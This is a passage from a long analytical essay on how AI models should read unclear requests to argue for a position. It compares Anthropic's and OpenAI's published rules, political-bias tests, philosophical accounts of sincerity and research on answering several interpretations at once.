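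Anthropic added this interpretation to Claude's instructions in October 2024. The fullest version, which the company wrote for Haiku 3.5, appears in *System Prompts* (2026), its archive of older instructions. When a user explicitly asked Claude to argue for, defend or explain the reasons for a position that Claude considered controversial, wrong, complex or harmful, Claude was to treat this as a request for "the best hypothetical defense of the position". It was always to produce the argument rather than a balanced account, and to avoid the first person. It was not to do this when a user merely stated an opinion.

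The ban on questions is the most striking part, because Anthropic gave Sonnet 3.5 nearly the opposite instruction on the same day. In a passage about requests that seemed harmful, it told the model that whenever it tried to interpret a request, it should end by asking whether it had understood correctly. The two instructions cover different situations, but they show that Anthropic saw the value of checking a guess and decided that a request for an argument didn't call for it.

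The Haiku version, unlike the later ones, told Claude to follow the argument with a neutral assessment of how strong and accurate it was. The owner of the small firm would have found this useful, since it comes close to the judgement she wanted. Under the current rule she gets the opposing arguments but doesn't learn whether they succeed.

Anthropic then left the rule on advocacy out of all its instructions for Opus 4, though from 31 July 2025 they told the model to critically evaluate any ideas people presented to it and to offer its criticisms as its own opinion. On 5 August the company published instructions for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and only those for Opus 4.1 contained the rule. Anyone who switched between the two models that month may have changed the default reading of their requests without knowing that a default existed.

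In the version that returned, Claude "should not reflexively treat this as a request for its own views". The word "reflexively" left Claude free to conclude, on reflection, that a particular user did want its opinion. The current sentence omits that word, so taken literally, the rule has become stricter. Anthropic may not have intended the change, since it shortened many other sentences in the same instructions at around the same time.

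### OpenAI's clause on arguing any side

OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a similar clause on presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. An assistant should normally answer from an objective point of view, but it shouldn't insist on this when the user wants to explore a particular perspective. If asked, it should give the strongest arguments for that perspective.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the user wants support for a three-storey limit on buildings, the same sort of request as the one about the four-day week. Another example concerns Stalin. Readers could much more easily mistake a defence of building limits for the assistant's own opinion than a defence of Stalin, because few would expect an assistant to side with him. In a third example, the user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," which invites the assistant to argue for taxes without explicitly asking it to. An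 assistant that follows the clause would presumably argue just as hard against taxes if the user had started by praising them.

OpenAI's first *Model Spec*, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", under which the assistant was to inform people, not influence them. By itself, this would seem to rule out accepting the challenge about taxes. However, OpenAI added that an assistant could write persuasive material on request, for instance to help someone practise for a debate or improve a draft. In those cases the material is meant to persuade somebody other than the user, or nobody. The user who says "Change my mind" asks to be persuaded himself, and the newer document lets the assistant try.

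OpenAI's clause covers what the assistant should do once a user has asked for one side, while Anthropic's rule also covers when to conclude that a user has asked. If it's unclear whether "make the case for X" is such a request, an assistant following OpenAI's clause has to fall back on the general guideline about assumptions and questions.

### What the companies' political tests reward

Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025. In November, Anthropic described how it trains Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" and released an automated method for measuring this (Fortune, 2025). Fortune presented the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI" as context for the announcement. Political pressure may have encouraged Anthropic to publish, but it can't explain the rule on advocacy, which the company had already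 written in October 2024.

Anthropic's test consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair set the same task from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for a policy and another against it. A Claude model scores whether the two answers are equally thorough and willing, whether each acknowledges opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. On even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did slightly better, at 97% and 96%, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Acknowledgement of opposing views was much rarer, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 28% for Sonnet 4.5.

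Anthropic had run a similar test when it released Sonnet 4.5, using requests for and against proposals such as student loan forgiveness. *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi's commentary on the company's report, states that the model treated the two sides differently 3.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Most of the differences were in caveats. thezvi objects that this "feels more like a debate club test". Far more than 3.3% of political questions have an answer that is at least roughly right, so a model that followed the evidence would treat the two sides differently more often.

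That complaint describes well what such tests reward. A model that writes two equally good briefs gets full marks for even-handedness. If it instead gives its own view whenever it has one, it will write one warm answer and one reluctant one, and lose marks even if its view is correct. But the tests don't single out the performance reading as the best one, because a model could also do well by replying to both prompts with the same balanced survey, which would gain marks for acknowledging opposing views too. And because Anthropic's prompts mostly specify what to write, a high score can't show that a model has understood what an ambiguous request was for.

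OpenAI's test, *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025), works differently. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. For each topic there are five versions of the question, from one with a strong liberal slant to one with a strong conservative slant. A model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the question
- stating political opinions as the model's own
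- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed signs of bias. Strongly slanted liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly slanted conservative ones.

Both tests penalise a model for showing its own opinions, but they treat one-sided argument differently. An assistant that answered OpenAI's slanted questions by arguing vigorously for the user's side would be marked down for amplifying the slant and for uneven coverage. Anthropic's prompts call for vigorous one-sided arguments, and its test marks down a model that holds back on one side. Each approach makes sense for its own prompts, and together they suggest that both companies distinguish a request for advocacy from a loaded question.

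At least one more recent Anthropic system card, the report the company issues with a new model, still has a section on political bias and even-handedness, next to one on election integrity. These measurements concern politics, so good results on them don't tell us whether it is right to treat a question about someone's back as a request for a performance.

### The rule on the three examples

The rule of treating a request as a performance is well suited to a request for arguments for a four-day week. The policy has real defenders, and an assistant that supplies their arguments hasn't endorsed either side. A misreading usually does little harm, and only the owner of the firm loses out.

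The rule is harder to apply to "Make the case for me quitting my job," because it calls for the best case that the position's defenders would make, and this position may have no defender except the user. The argument from scale is also weaker here, since telling one person that her plan looks risky doesn't tilt a public debate. Anthropic also instructs Claude to give people the facts they need to decide financial questions for themselves and to avoid confident recommendations, which a spirited case for resigning would resemble.

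Following the rule literally gives a poor result for bed rest as a treatment for back pain. Anthropic lists empirical positions among those the rule covers, and this one is not nearly extreme enough for the exception. Under the rule, then, Claude should write the best case its defenders would make. Those defenders are mostly out of date, and the best case for a discredited treatment is persuasive only if it leaves out why doctors abandoned it. A user in pain would find the useful information at the end, among the opposing views, and might not read that far.

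Anthropic could reply that Claude also has instructions to use accurate medical information, and that a sensible model would put the correction first. It probably would, but then the good answer comes from the instruction about medicine, and the rule about advocacy makes that answer harder to reach.

### A question with no verb of advocacy

"Why is a four-day week the best option?" is a harder test of the argument from convention, because it contains no "argue", "defend" or "make the case". If anything, a "why" question conventionally asks for an explanation that the answerer believes. Someone who asks why the sky is blue wants the actual reason, not the best case that supporters of some theory could offer. The argument from convention therefore implies that an assistant should answer this question sincerely, and should say so if it doubts that the four-day week is best.

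Anthropic's rules don't settle how Claude should read the request. The current rule on advocacy includes "explain", so Claude could treat the question as a request to explain a position. The Haiku version covered explicit requests for the reasons behind a view but excluded users who merely expressed one, and this user has done both in one sentence. Anthropic's August 2025 instructions for Opus 4.1 included both the rule on advocacy and an instruction to check messages for false presuppositions. Claude would write the supporters' case if it followed the first and check whether the premise was true if it followed the second.

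Another problem for the argument from convention is that many users probably don't choose carefully between "Why is X the best option?" and "Make the case for X." If they use the two more or less interchangeably, either wording is weaker evidence of what they want than the argument implies.

### Letting context override the default

Defenders of the policy can reasonably reply to most of this that a default applies only when nothing else settles the question. Suppose the firm's owner has already explained that she has twelve employees and must choose by Friday. If she then types "make the case for a four-day week", she is most likely asking for advice, and an assistant that produces a debate speech has ignored what she told it. A company that runs a debating app can make a speech the more likely request by describing its users in its instructions. Anthropic's word "reflexively" allowed for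 such adjustments, and nothing in the newer sentence suggests that Anthropic wants Claude to disregard the rest of the conversation.

This helps only if there is some context, and the default matters most when a chat opens with a bare request. Even a bare request carries some information. The word "me" in the request about quitting suggests that the user is about to make a decision. A medical subject on which the evidence is settled suggests that a one-sided answer could hurt someone. An assistant could treat requests about public controversies with real defenders as performances, but not requests that suggest a personal decision or a risk of harm.

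That version is much easier to defend, but it loses part of the policy's appeal, which was that the assistant would keep its own opinions out of the answer. Now the assistant has to decide whether a question is open or settled before it can choose a frame, and that decision is itself an opinion. The decision is easy for bed rest and the four-day week, but in many political disputes the two sides disagree about whether the evidence is settled.

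## The case for answering with the assistant's own view

An assistant that treats every unclear request as a call for advocacy leaves the firm's owner with a brief that she may take for advice. The opposite policy is for the assistant to say only what it holds true, even if that disappoints someone who wanted a speech. The argument for this policy runs as follows:

1. People take speech as sincere unless something signals otherwise.
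2. A user whose request has an unclear frame has given no clear signal that she expects a performance.
3. She is therefore likely to take an unmarked one-sided answer as the assistant's judgement and to rely on it.
4. An assistant should not lead people to rely on claims, or on an overall impression, that it does not itself hold true.
5. So when the frame is unclear, the assistant should say only what it holds true.

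Most of the evidence concerns the first premise, but critics are more likely to dispute the second, because they think "make the case" is a clear enough signal. The conclusion also doesn't fully follow, since the premises rule out only unlabeled one-sided text, and adding a label might work as well as changing the content. Defenders can reply that readers skim labels and lose them when copying text, whereas an objection inside the argument is harder to lose.

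### Why people presume sincerity

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in conversation assume they are cooperating. His maxim of quality tells speakers to try to say what is true, and not to say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. A speaker who breaks the maxim without showing it misleads the listener. When a speaker breaks it openly, the listener still relies on it to work out what the speaker means. If someone says "Lovely weather" in a downpour, the listener looks for another meaning because the literal one is obviously false.

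A brief arguing for the four-day week can follow this maxim, since every sentence in it could be true. It might still break Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires. Leaving out the objections is uncooperative if the purpose is to help the owner decide, but not if it is to write a debate speech. Grice's account explains why she would trust the brief, but the assistant can't use it to work out which purpose she has.

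The philosopher David Lewis gave trust a larger role in *Languages and Language* (1975), which argues that a population uses a language by keeping up a convention of truthfulness and trust. Speakers try not to say false things, hearers tend to believe what they hear, and each side has reason to continue as long as the other does. On this account, the owner is doing her part in the convention when she believes the assistant, rather than being gullible, and an assistant that says something it doesn't believe takes advantage of her trust.

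But Lewis also considered restricting the convention to serious communication, in which both parties know that the hearer wants to learn whether something is true and that the speaker wants to tell her. When a request's frame is unclear, the parties lack this shared knowledge, so it is doubtful that the restricted convention covers "make the case for a four-day week."

The deception researcher Timothy Levine set out truth-default theory in 2014. He holds that people usually believe a message without considering whether it might be deceptive. They become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction with known facts or a warning from someone else.

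In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo pooled studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether speakers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, even though the task had alerted them that speakers might be lying. In later experiments by Clare and Levine, people who listed their thoughts about a message seldom mentioned deception unless the researchers prompted them.

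The default also serves people well most of the time. When Serota, Levine and Boster surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2010, about 60% reported telling no lies in the previous day, and roughly 5% told nearly half of all the lies.

These studies support the first premise well, but their participants judged whether a speaker was lying, not whether a text was a performance. Experiments on how readers attribute attitudes to writers address that more directly. Levine's triggers also support critics of the second premise, since a student who has just typed her side of a debate knows why the answer is one-sided. But the premise can still be true of the next reader when it is false of the user. The employee's manager, for example, hasn't seen the request, so nothing has put him on his guard.

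### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

People can argue for things they don't believe without doing much harm, so defenders of the policy need a reason to hold an assistant to a stricter standard. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives two. The first is that the usual checks on lying work badly for machines. Courts and the public often look for an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for an AI system, and nobody can hold a chatbot personally liable as they might an employee. One system could also tell personalised lies to millions of people.

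The second reason is that high standards may be easier to apply to AI systems than to people. The systems could perhaps meet them more consistently, and their statements would be easier to monitor and check automatically. People may also care less about protecting a machine's right to lie than their own.

Evans and colleagues recommend *truthfulness*, saying only what is true, over *honesty*, saying only what one believes. An evaluator can test truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, without settling what it means for a model to believe something. A system with strong incentives to state a falsehood might also come to believe it and so pass an honesty test. Because no system can be right every time, they propose prohibiting *negligent falsehoods*, statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

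This supports the policy well in the back pain case, because any current model should recognise as false the claim that bed rest speeds recovery from an ordinary bad back. It gives less support in the case of the four-day week, because a brief made up of true sentences contains no falsehood, negligent or otherwise. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that there are plenty of ways to deceive people using only true facts.

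*Truthful AI* proposes judging a system by what it said, not by the effects, because tracing harm is difficult and expensive. To cover the brief, defenders of the own-view policy have to extend this standard from statements to overall impressions. Evaluators would then have to decide which missing objections mattered, and they would disagree about that more often than about whether a single sentence is false. The standard also does little about attributed claims. "Supporters say that rest heals the back" is true if supporters do say so, but a person in pain may remember only "rest heals the back."

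Another reply concerns who decides what is true. Evans and colleagues themselves worry that political interests could capture the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda, or that those institutions could accidentally entrench current opinion. They therefore want rules to prohibit egregious untruths without forcing AI systems to agree, and they would encourage systems to propose alternative views while remaining truthful. An assistant that argued only for its own conclusions would technically meet their standard but weaken this safeguard, because the views it rejected would lose a capable advocate.

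### OpenAI's rule against lying

Under the "Do not lie" clause in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the assistant should not, by default, mislead users, developers or third parties. The clause covers untrue statements and "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. It also forbids white lies. For example, if a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, the assistant may not reply that she surely will.

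Explicit instructions from OpenAI, a developer or a user can override the clause, but implicit ones cannot. In OpenAI's examples, one developer tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4, so Fred may dodge questions about its model. Another tells an assistant never to use the word "delve" but doesn't ask for secrecy, so the assistant must admit the restriction if a user asks about it. The clause also doesn't apply when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, like the satirist who asks for invented statistics.

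Neither provision clearly covers "Make the case for a four-day working week." The firm's owner hasn't told the assistant to leave out the objections. At most she has implied it, which is not enough to override the clause. Nor does the exemption clearly apply. The satirist can't be misled by figures he asked the assistant to make up, but the owner hasn't asked for anything made up, and she normally uses the assistant to find things out. If neither applies, the default stands, and the assistant should not withhold objections that would materially change her understanding. This is close to the own-view policy.

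OpenAI's examples make this less certain. In the approved answer to the request for an argument against tall buildings, the assistant states flatly that urban areas should limit building heights, with no label. It answers "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" the same way. OpenAI evidently considers these requests explicit enough by themselves. If "change my mind" is enough, "make the case" may be too, but the clause doesn't define how explicit an instruction has to be.

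The instruction can also come from someone other than the reader. In another example, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the approved reply begins with "No." OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. The override is explicit, as the clause requires, but the user has every reason to think the answer is sincere.

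OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old version and found that users must still be explicit to override user-level principles, while contextual cues can override weaker guidelines.

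The new version of the Model Spec is clearer about requests for one side. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a perspective, but it should not infer that they want one merely from a guess about what they would like to hear. This largely settles how to read "Why is a four-day week the best option?", since the user seems to favour the idea but has not explicitly asked for advocacy. It is still arguable whether "Make the case" counts as an explicit request.

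### What the policy produces

An assistant that follows the policy still tries to help. It makes the strongest case it honestly can, includes the weak points and adds its own verdict.

On the four-day week, the assistant can cite a British trial that the campaign group 4 Day Week Global ran in 2022. In that trial, 61 employers cut hours without cutting pay, and 56 of them decided to carry on afterwards. Staff reported less burnout and revenue held up. The assistant would add that these employers had volunteered and that the trial had no comparison group, so other firms might do worse. It would also mention that a small firm that must answer phones five days a week may have to hire cover. It might conclude that an office firm has good reason to try the idea for a few months, with a date set for going back if it fails.

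The owner gets what she wanted. The student gets most of the arguments and a preview of the rebuttals, though she will have to rewrite the speech. The employee has to delete the verdict before his manager sees the memo.

The assistant can argue for the resignation only from what the user has said about it. If she has mentioned that she is exhausted and that her manager refuses to change her hours, it can honestly call both good reasons to leave. But it can't honestly tell her to resign without knowing whether she has savings or another job lined up. It has to say that the case for resigning is fairly strong if she has an offer and much weaker if she would be living on credit by March.

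OpenAI's *Model Spec* discourages going further than that. When a user who has lost interest in her boyfriend asks whether to break up with him, the approved reply begins, "Only you can decide what's right for you." A reply that begins "Honestly? Yes" is a violation because it answers the question for her. An assistant can follow this guidance and still be frank by judging the arguments and leaving the decision to the user.

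The honest case for bed rest is very short. Lying down can ease severe pain for a while. For people with sciatica (pain running down the leg), a 2010 Cochrane review found little or no difference between advice to rest and advice to stay active. For ordinary back pain, the review found small benefits from staying active. The assistant would therefore start by saying that it can't make a good case for bed rest as a treatment, and then mention these points. A medical student who wanted the old argument as an exercise would have to ask again, but a person in pain would get the useful advice first.

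### Users who wanted advocacy

The most obvious objection is that the policy withholds what many users asked for. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that it isn't enough to hear opposing arguments from one's own teachers, and that one should hear them "from persons who actually believe them". An assistant that shares the sceptic's doubts about the four-day week can't offer her a believer's argument under any policy, but it comes closer by arguing the case wholeheartedly than by repeatedly qualifying it.

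The policy is only a default, though, so a clear request overrides it. The sceptic can get the performance she wanted by sending one more message, such as "argue it as supporters would".

That works if the sceptic realises that she has to ask. If she doesn't, she may read a half-hearted case and conclude that supporters have nothing better. Like the owner, she doesn't notice her misreading, but she makes the opposite mistake, taking the assistant's judgement for the best case available. Her mistake is usually less harmful because it leaves her existing belief unchanged, but the own-view policy causes it and advocacy would have prevented it.

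Some people will also find the policy presumptuous. The new *Model Spec*, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant does something similar when someone asks for an argument and it gives advice instead, because it thinks advice would be better for her. The objection is weaker when the request could mean either, since any policy that doesn't ask has to guess.

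### Influence and reticence

The argument from scale is a reason against this policy, but not against all influence. Stray points out that nobody should train an AI to have no effect on what people believe, because such an AI would lie to stop them from changing their minds. Some influence is good, such as telling someone with back pain to keep moving.

For controversial subjects, Stray proposes a test he calls *maximum equal approval*. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. A verdict would often fail this test, because the people it goes against are less likely to approve, even if the assistant has described their reasons fairly.

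Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such verdicts. Under OpenAI's October 2025 document, the assistant may never steer users to pursue its own agenda. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, but it should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI concedes that this approach may be controversial, because the assistant may stay neutral on matters some people consider morally wrong.

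Anthropic's September 2026 instructions tell Claude Fable 5.1 to be cautious about sharing opinions on currently contested political topics. Claude may decline to give an opinion, as a person might at work, and describe the existing positions instead. When it does share its views, it should avoid being heavy-handed or repetitive.

The assistant can follow these rules and still be sincere. A doctor who won't tell patients how she votes hasn't lied to them, and the fourth premise only requires the assistant to believe what it puts forward. But together, the rules and the premise leave the policy with little to offer on contested politics. If the assistant may give neither an unmarked brief nor a verdict, it has to give a balanced survey. OpenAI's approved answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" is such a survey, with revenue and fairness on one side and investment and capital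 flight on the other. That is a reasonable reply to a question about taxes, but someone who typed "make the case for higher taxes" would get neither the case nor an opinion on it.

### Does a language model have a view to give?

The policy also assumes that the assistant has views of its own, and the companies describe this differently. When no developer has set a viewpoint, one of OpenAI's approved replies to the question about affirmative action includes "I don't have any opinions on that." When a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, OpenAI approves a reply that chooses "yes" by flipping an imaginary coin, which doesn't express a view. Anthropic tells Claude that it needn't deny having opinions.

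*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that an assistant has a view before it answers. It describes a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, so it never had one in mind. An assistant's verdict on the four-day week might likewise be fluent and consistent with the conversation but settled only as the assistant writes it.

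Some evidence suggests that this is more of a problem for political opinions than for facts. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models gave different answers to a political questionnaire depending on its phrasing and whether they were forced to choose. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers to factual questions were right. Today's models are far more capable, so the size of the difference may have changed.

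Defenders of the policy can define the assistant's view as the answer it gives repeatedly when asked in neutral words, much as Pradhan and colleagues did when they measured models' positions. They don't need to show that the model has beliefs in the human sense. If the answer changes with the wording, the assistant has no view on that question and should be honest that it can't reach a firm conclusion. For factual claims, defenders can follow *Truthful AI* and check what the assistant says against the evidence, whatever is happening inside the model.

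Meeting this working definition doesn't show that a view deserves any weight. A model might favour the four-day week in all six trials because of something in its training data or its developer's instructions. Its judgement on bed rest is easier to trust, because a reader can check it against the clinical trials.

### Limiting the policy to facts and personal advice

Many of these difficulties shrink if the policy covers only factual claims and personal advice. On factual claims, the assistant's view is fairly stable and others can check it. In personal advice, one user bears most of the consequences, so the argument from scale is weak. The policy loses little by leaving out contested questions of value, because the rules of reticence apply to them and a model's opinions on them are the hardest to justify.

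The limit can apply to individual claims rather than whole topics. The request "Make the case for a four-day week" raises questions of fact, such as what happened to revenue in the British trial, and a question of value, whether a society should prefer free time to higher output. The assistant can be strict about the factual questions and present the value question as supporters see it. Judging one claim at a time makes it easier to decide whether a question is open or settled.

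Even so, the two categories overlap with politics. A user who asks for the case for voting for a particular party wants help with a personal decision, but the rules of reticence are meant to keep the assistant from giving a verdict. In this case the assistant would have to correct false claims about the party's record without saying how the user should vote.

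## Answering at once and saying which reading was taken

An assistant can answer an unclear request immediately and make the frame clear in the answer. Users then don't have to wait while it asks a question, and none are left relying on the wrong kind of text because it guessed silently. For example, if a user asks for the case for voting for a party, the assistant can present it as the case the party's supporters make, without having to give a verdict.

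### Five ways to answer

Suppose a user has mentioned that she has been exhausted for months and that her manager won't change her hours. She then types "make the case for me quitting my job". An assistant that gives no sign of the frame might write:

> You've been exhausted for months, and your manager has already refused to change your hours. Next year will be the same. Every month you stay leaves you with less energy to find something better.

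The assistant doesn't know that next year will be the same. An advocate can say it will be, but an adviser shouldn't, and the user can't tell whether she is reading advocacy or advice. The assistant could deal with this in five ways.

| Policy | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Add a frame marker | "Here's how someone who wanted you to leave would put it." Then the argument. |
| Add opposing points | The marker and the argument, then: "Someone who wanted you to stay would say that it's easier to find a job while you have one, and that your next manager may be no more flexible." |
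| Add an assessment | The marker and the argument, then: "My own view is that the hours are a good reason to leave, but I'd find another job first unless you have savings to live on." |
| Answer both readings | "The case for leaving is that you're worn out and your manager won't budge. If you want my advice, start applying now and resign when you have an offer." |
| State the assumption | "I'm giving you only the arguments for leaving. If you're still deciding, tell me and I'll weigh them up with you." Then the argument. |

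The marker has to suit the subject. "Supporters argue" works for the four-day week but not for one user's resignation, so the sample has to attribute the argument to an imagined person who wants her to leave. For bed rest, the marker can also include the most important fact, as in "Doctors no longer advise this for ordinary back pain, but here is the case they used to make."

### What a reader learns from each part

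The user learns from the marker that the argument is not the assistant's recommendation, but she doesn't learn what the assistant would recommend or what someone on the other side would say.

She can see the objections, but not how much weight the assistant gives them. An adviser who thought her resignation reckless and one who thought it overdue could both point out that it's easier to find a job while you have one. If the assistant adds objections to every argument as a matter of policy, she can't infer anything about its view from their presence.

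If the assistant doesn't say which reading it took, including opposing points may even make a misreading more likely. Someone who mentions the objections and still argues for leaving sounds as if they have weighed them, which is one reason good advocates concede a point or two. Six paragraphs for leaving and two sentences against can also look like careful judgement, when the assistant only wrote what it thought the user had asked for. Or the user may take the objections as the conclusion because they come last.

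Only the assessment shows what the assistant thinks. It is also the hardest part to write well in one line, because the assistant often lacks the facts it needs. In the sample, the assistant has to make its advice depend on her savings. On contested political questions, the companies' reticence rules mostly prevent it from giving an assessment.

Answering both readings gives the user two short answers. A student with a debate tomorrow would get half a speech and some advice she doesn't need. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to the company's desktop app for office work, suggests a similar approach, in which users ask for three ways Claude could take a rough request, "with a quick sample of each". Without samples, the user has to reply before getting anything to read, as happened in the exchange on Language Log, where Claude described several pieces it could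 write but wrote none of them.

A stated assumption describes what the assistant decided to do, while a marker describes the text, so a later reader who never saw the request can still use the marker. The stated assumption may be more helpful to the user, because she learns that she could have had a different answer, and she may not have noticed that her words had two meanings. It works best before the argument, while she still cares which answer she is getting.

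### The two instructions in Claude's prompt

Anthropic combines the marker with opposing points. Under the rule on advocacy in its September instructions for Fable 5.1 and its November instructions for Opus 5, "Claude frames it as the case others would make" and ends with "opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even for positions it agrees with". Including empirical disputes suits subjects like bed rest, where the main objection comes from clinical trials and not from people with other values.

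A writer who agrees with an argument can easily feel that it needs no reply, so Claude might otherwise add objections only to views it disliked. The phrase about agreement prevents this, so readers can't infer Claude's opinions from missing objections.

Under Anthropic's November instructions, Claude should also keep disclaimers and caveats brief and avoid stock phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat". It should generally not quote or paraphrase the user's messages, since that can seem rude. This makes it awkward to state an assumption, because the obvious way is to repeat the request and explain how one understood it. The sample in the table avoids the problem by describing the answer ("I'm giving you only the arguments for leaving").

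Nobody outside Anthropic knows how widely these instructions apply. For current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so a user who turns on search may not get the same instructions. Comparing Anthropic with other companies is harder still, since in April 2026 Willison described it as the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products.

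Responses depend on the model as well as the prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions.

### Training a model to list the readings

The most developed research on answering several readings at once is *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, first released in November 2025 by Irina Saparina and Mirella Lapata of the University of Edinburgh. They trained a small language model to respond to an ambiguous question with up to five interpretations, each followed by its own answer, and to a clear question with one interpretation and one answer.

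One of their examples uses a passage on the history of Silesia. The user has just asked when Bohemia ruled the region and now asks, "What other state ruled it?" That could mean the state before Bohemia (Greater Moravia), the state after it (Poland), or the ruler in the fourteenth century (the Holy Roman Empire). The trained model should give all three answers, each with the meaning it fits.

Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They scored ambiguous and clear questions differently:

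- For an ambiguous question, the score is *recall*, the share of the accepted answers that appear in the model's list. If the model names two of the three states and adds a wrong one, it scores two thirds, and the wrong one costs it nothing.
- For a clear question, the score is *precision*, the share of the model's list that is correct. If the model gives the right answer and an unnecessary second one, it scores a half.

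The scoring pairs each answer in the list with at most one accepted answer, so repeating an answer doesn't raise the score. It requires only the accepted answers, not written interpretations or clarifying questions. This makes the training data fairly easy to collect, since annotators who disagree already supply different answers to the same question.

They used three datasets. Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage, like the one on Silesia. Ambrosia contains requests to turn into database queries, such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. AmbiQT also contains database requests, but the model wasn't trained on it, so they used it to test whether the skill transfers. The main measure was *full coverage*, the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the model found every accepted answer.

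| Dataset | Small model, instructions only | Best result from a much larger model, instructions only | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | 45.5% | 50.4% | 61.0% |
| Ambrosia | 3.8% | 18.3% | 74.1% |
| AmbiQT | 9.3% | 38.2% | 49.1% |

The larger models had nearly sixty times as many parameters. Saparina and Lapata later tested GPT-5.4 on Ambrosia with the same written instructions, and it reached 16.0% at its highest reasoning effort. Newer models may well do better, but on this evidence, telling a model to look for several readings is much less effective than training it to do so.

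Three annotators judged whether each interpretation explained the answer paired with it, across 172 pairs. About 90% of their judgements on Abg-CoQA and 92% on Ambrosia were positive. The annotators ignored whether the answer was correct, so these figures measure only whether the interpretations fit the answers. Nobody measured whether the interpretations help users find the right answer faster.

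The approach handles clear questions poorly. On Abg-CoQA, precision for these was 40.6% before training and 40.7% after, so the model kept offering readings that nobody had in mind. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are better than a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake. That seems right for a query that deletes records, but a user who asks a clear question and gets two answers may find the assistant tiresome.

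On Abg-CoQA, the trained model's answers were closer to the accepted ones than those of a system that learned to ask first (83.0% against 75.1% by a measure of similarity in meaning). The system that asked was built on an older model, so the gap may partly reflect the models rather than the choice to answer or ask.

### From ambiguous facts to unclear frames

The format also works well for requests whose frame is unclear. An interpretation placed next to an answer serves the same purpose as a frame marker, and "make the case for X" has only two or three plausible readings, so a list of them would be short. In the study, the model sometimes wrote "The question is ambiguous" where it should have given an interpretation. An assistant could make the same mistake with frames by warning that "there are different ways to look at this", which looks like a frame marker but doesn't say whose view follows.

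The scoring works poorly for frames. For Abg-CoQA, it compares answers by the words they share. This distinguishes the Silesian answers, which have hardly any words in common, but an argument for the four-day week is nearly identical to the same argument introduced by "supporters would say", so that phrase would barely affect the score. For Ambrosia, the scoring runs the queries and compares the results, but an opinion has no result to compare. Training a model on frames would require a judge to check whose view each answer gives.

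Disagreement between annotators would also help less. Two annotators who both read "make the case" as a request for advocacy will each write a brief, and the data won't show that the user wanted advice.

The study suggests that an assistant might miss an unclear frame if it only checks whether its own answers vary. When the untrained model answered each question ten separate times, the ten answers together covered all the accepted ones for only 18.7% of the ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA, and on Ambrosia repeated sampling did no better than a single answer. The model mostly chose the same reading each time. If frames work the same way, an assistant could write ten briefs for the firm's owner and mistake the agreement between them for a sign that her request was clear.

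The mix of training examples could cause a similar problem. Most questions in these datasets are clear, and when Saparina and Lapata trained on the natural mix, full coverage on Ambrosia fell from 74.1% to 9.2%. They had to repeat the ambiguous examples until these outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Most requests to an assistant probably have clear frames too, so a model trained on ordinary conversations may learn to leave the frame unstated.

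An unintended reading does less harm when a request's frame is unclear, though. A user who wanted the budget limit applied only to thrillers has no use for a query that applies it to both genres. But the user thinking about her job may well benefit from both the argument for leaving and the advice to find another job first, even if she had only one in mind.

### Markers that readers stop noticing

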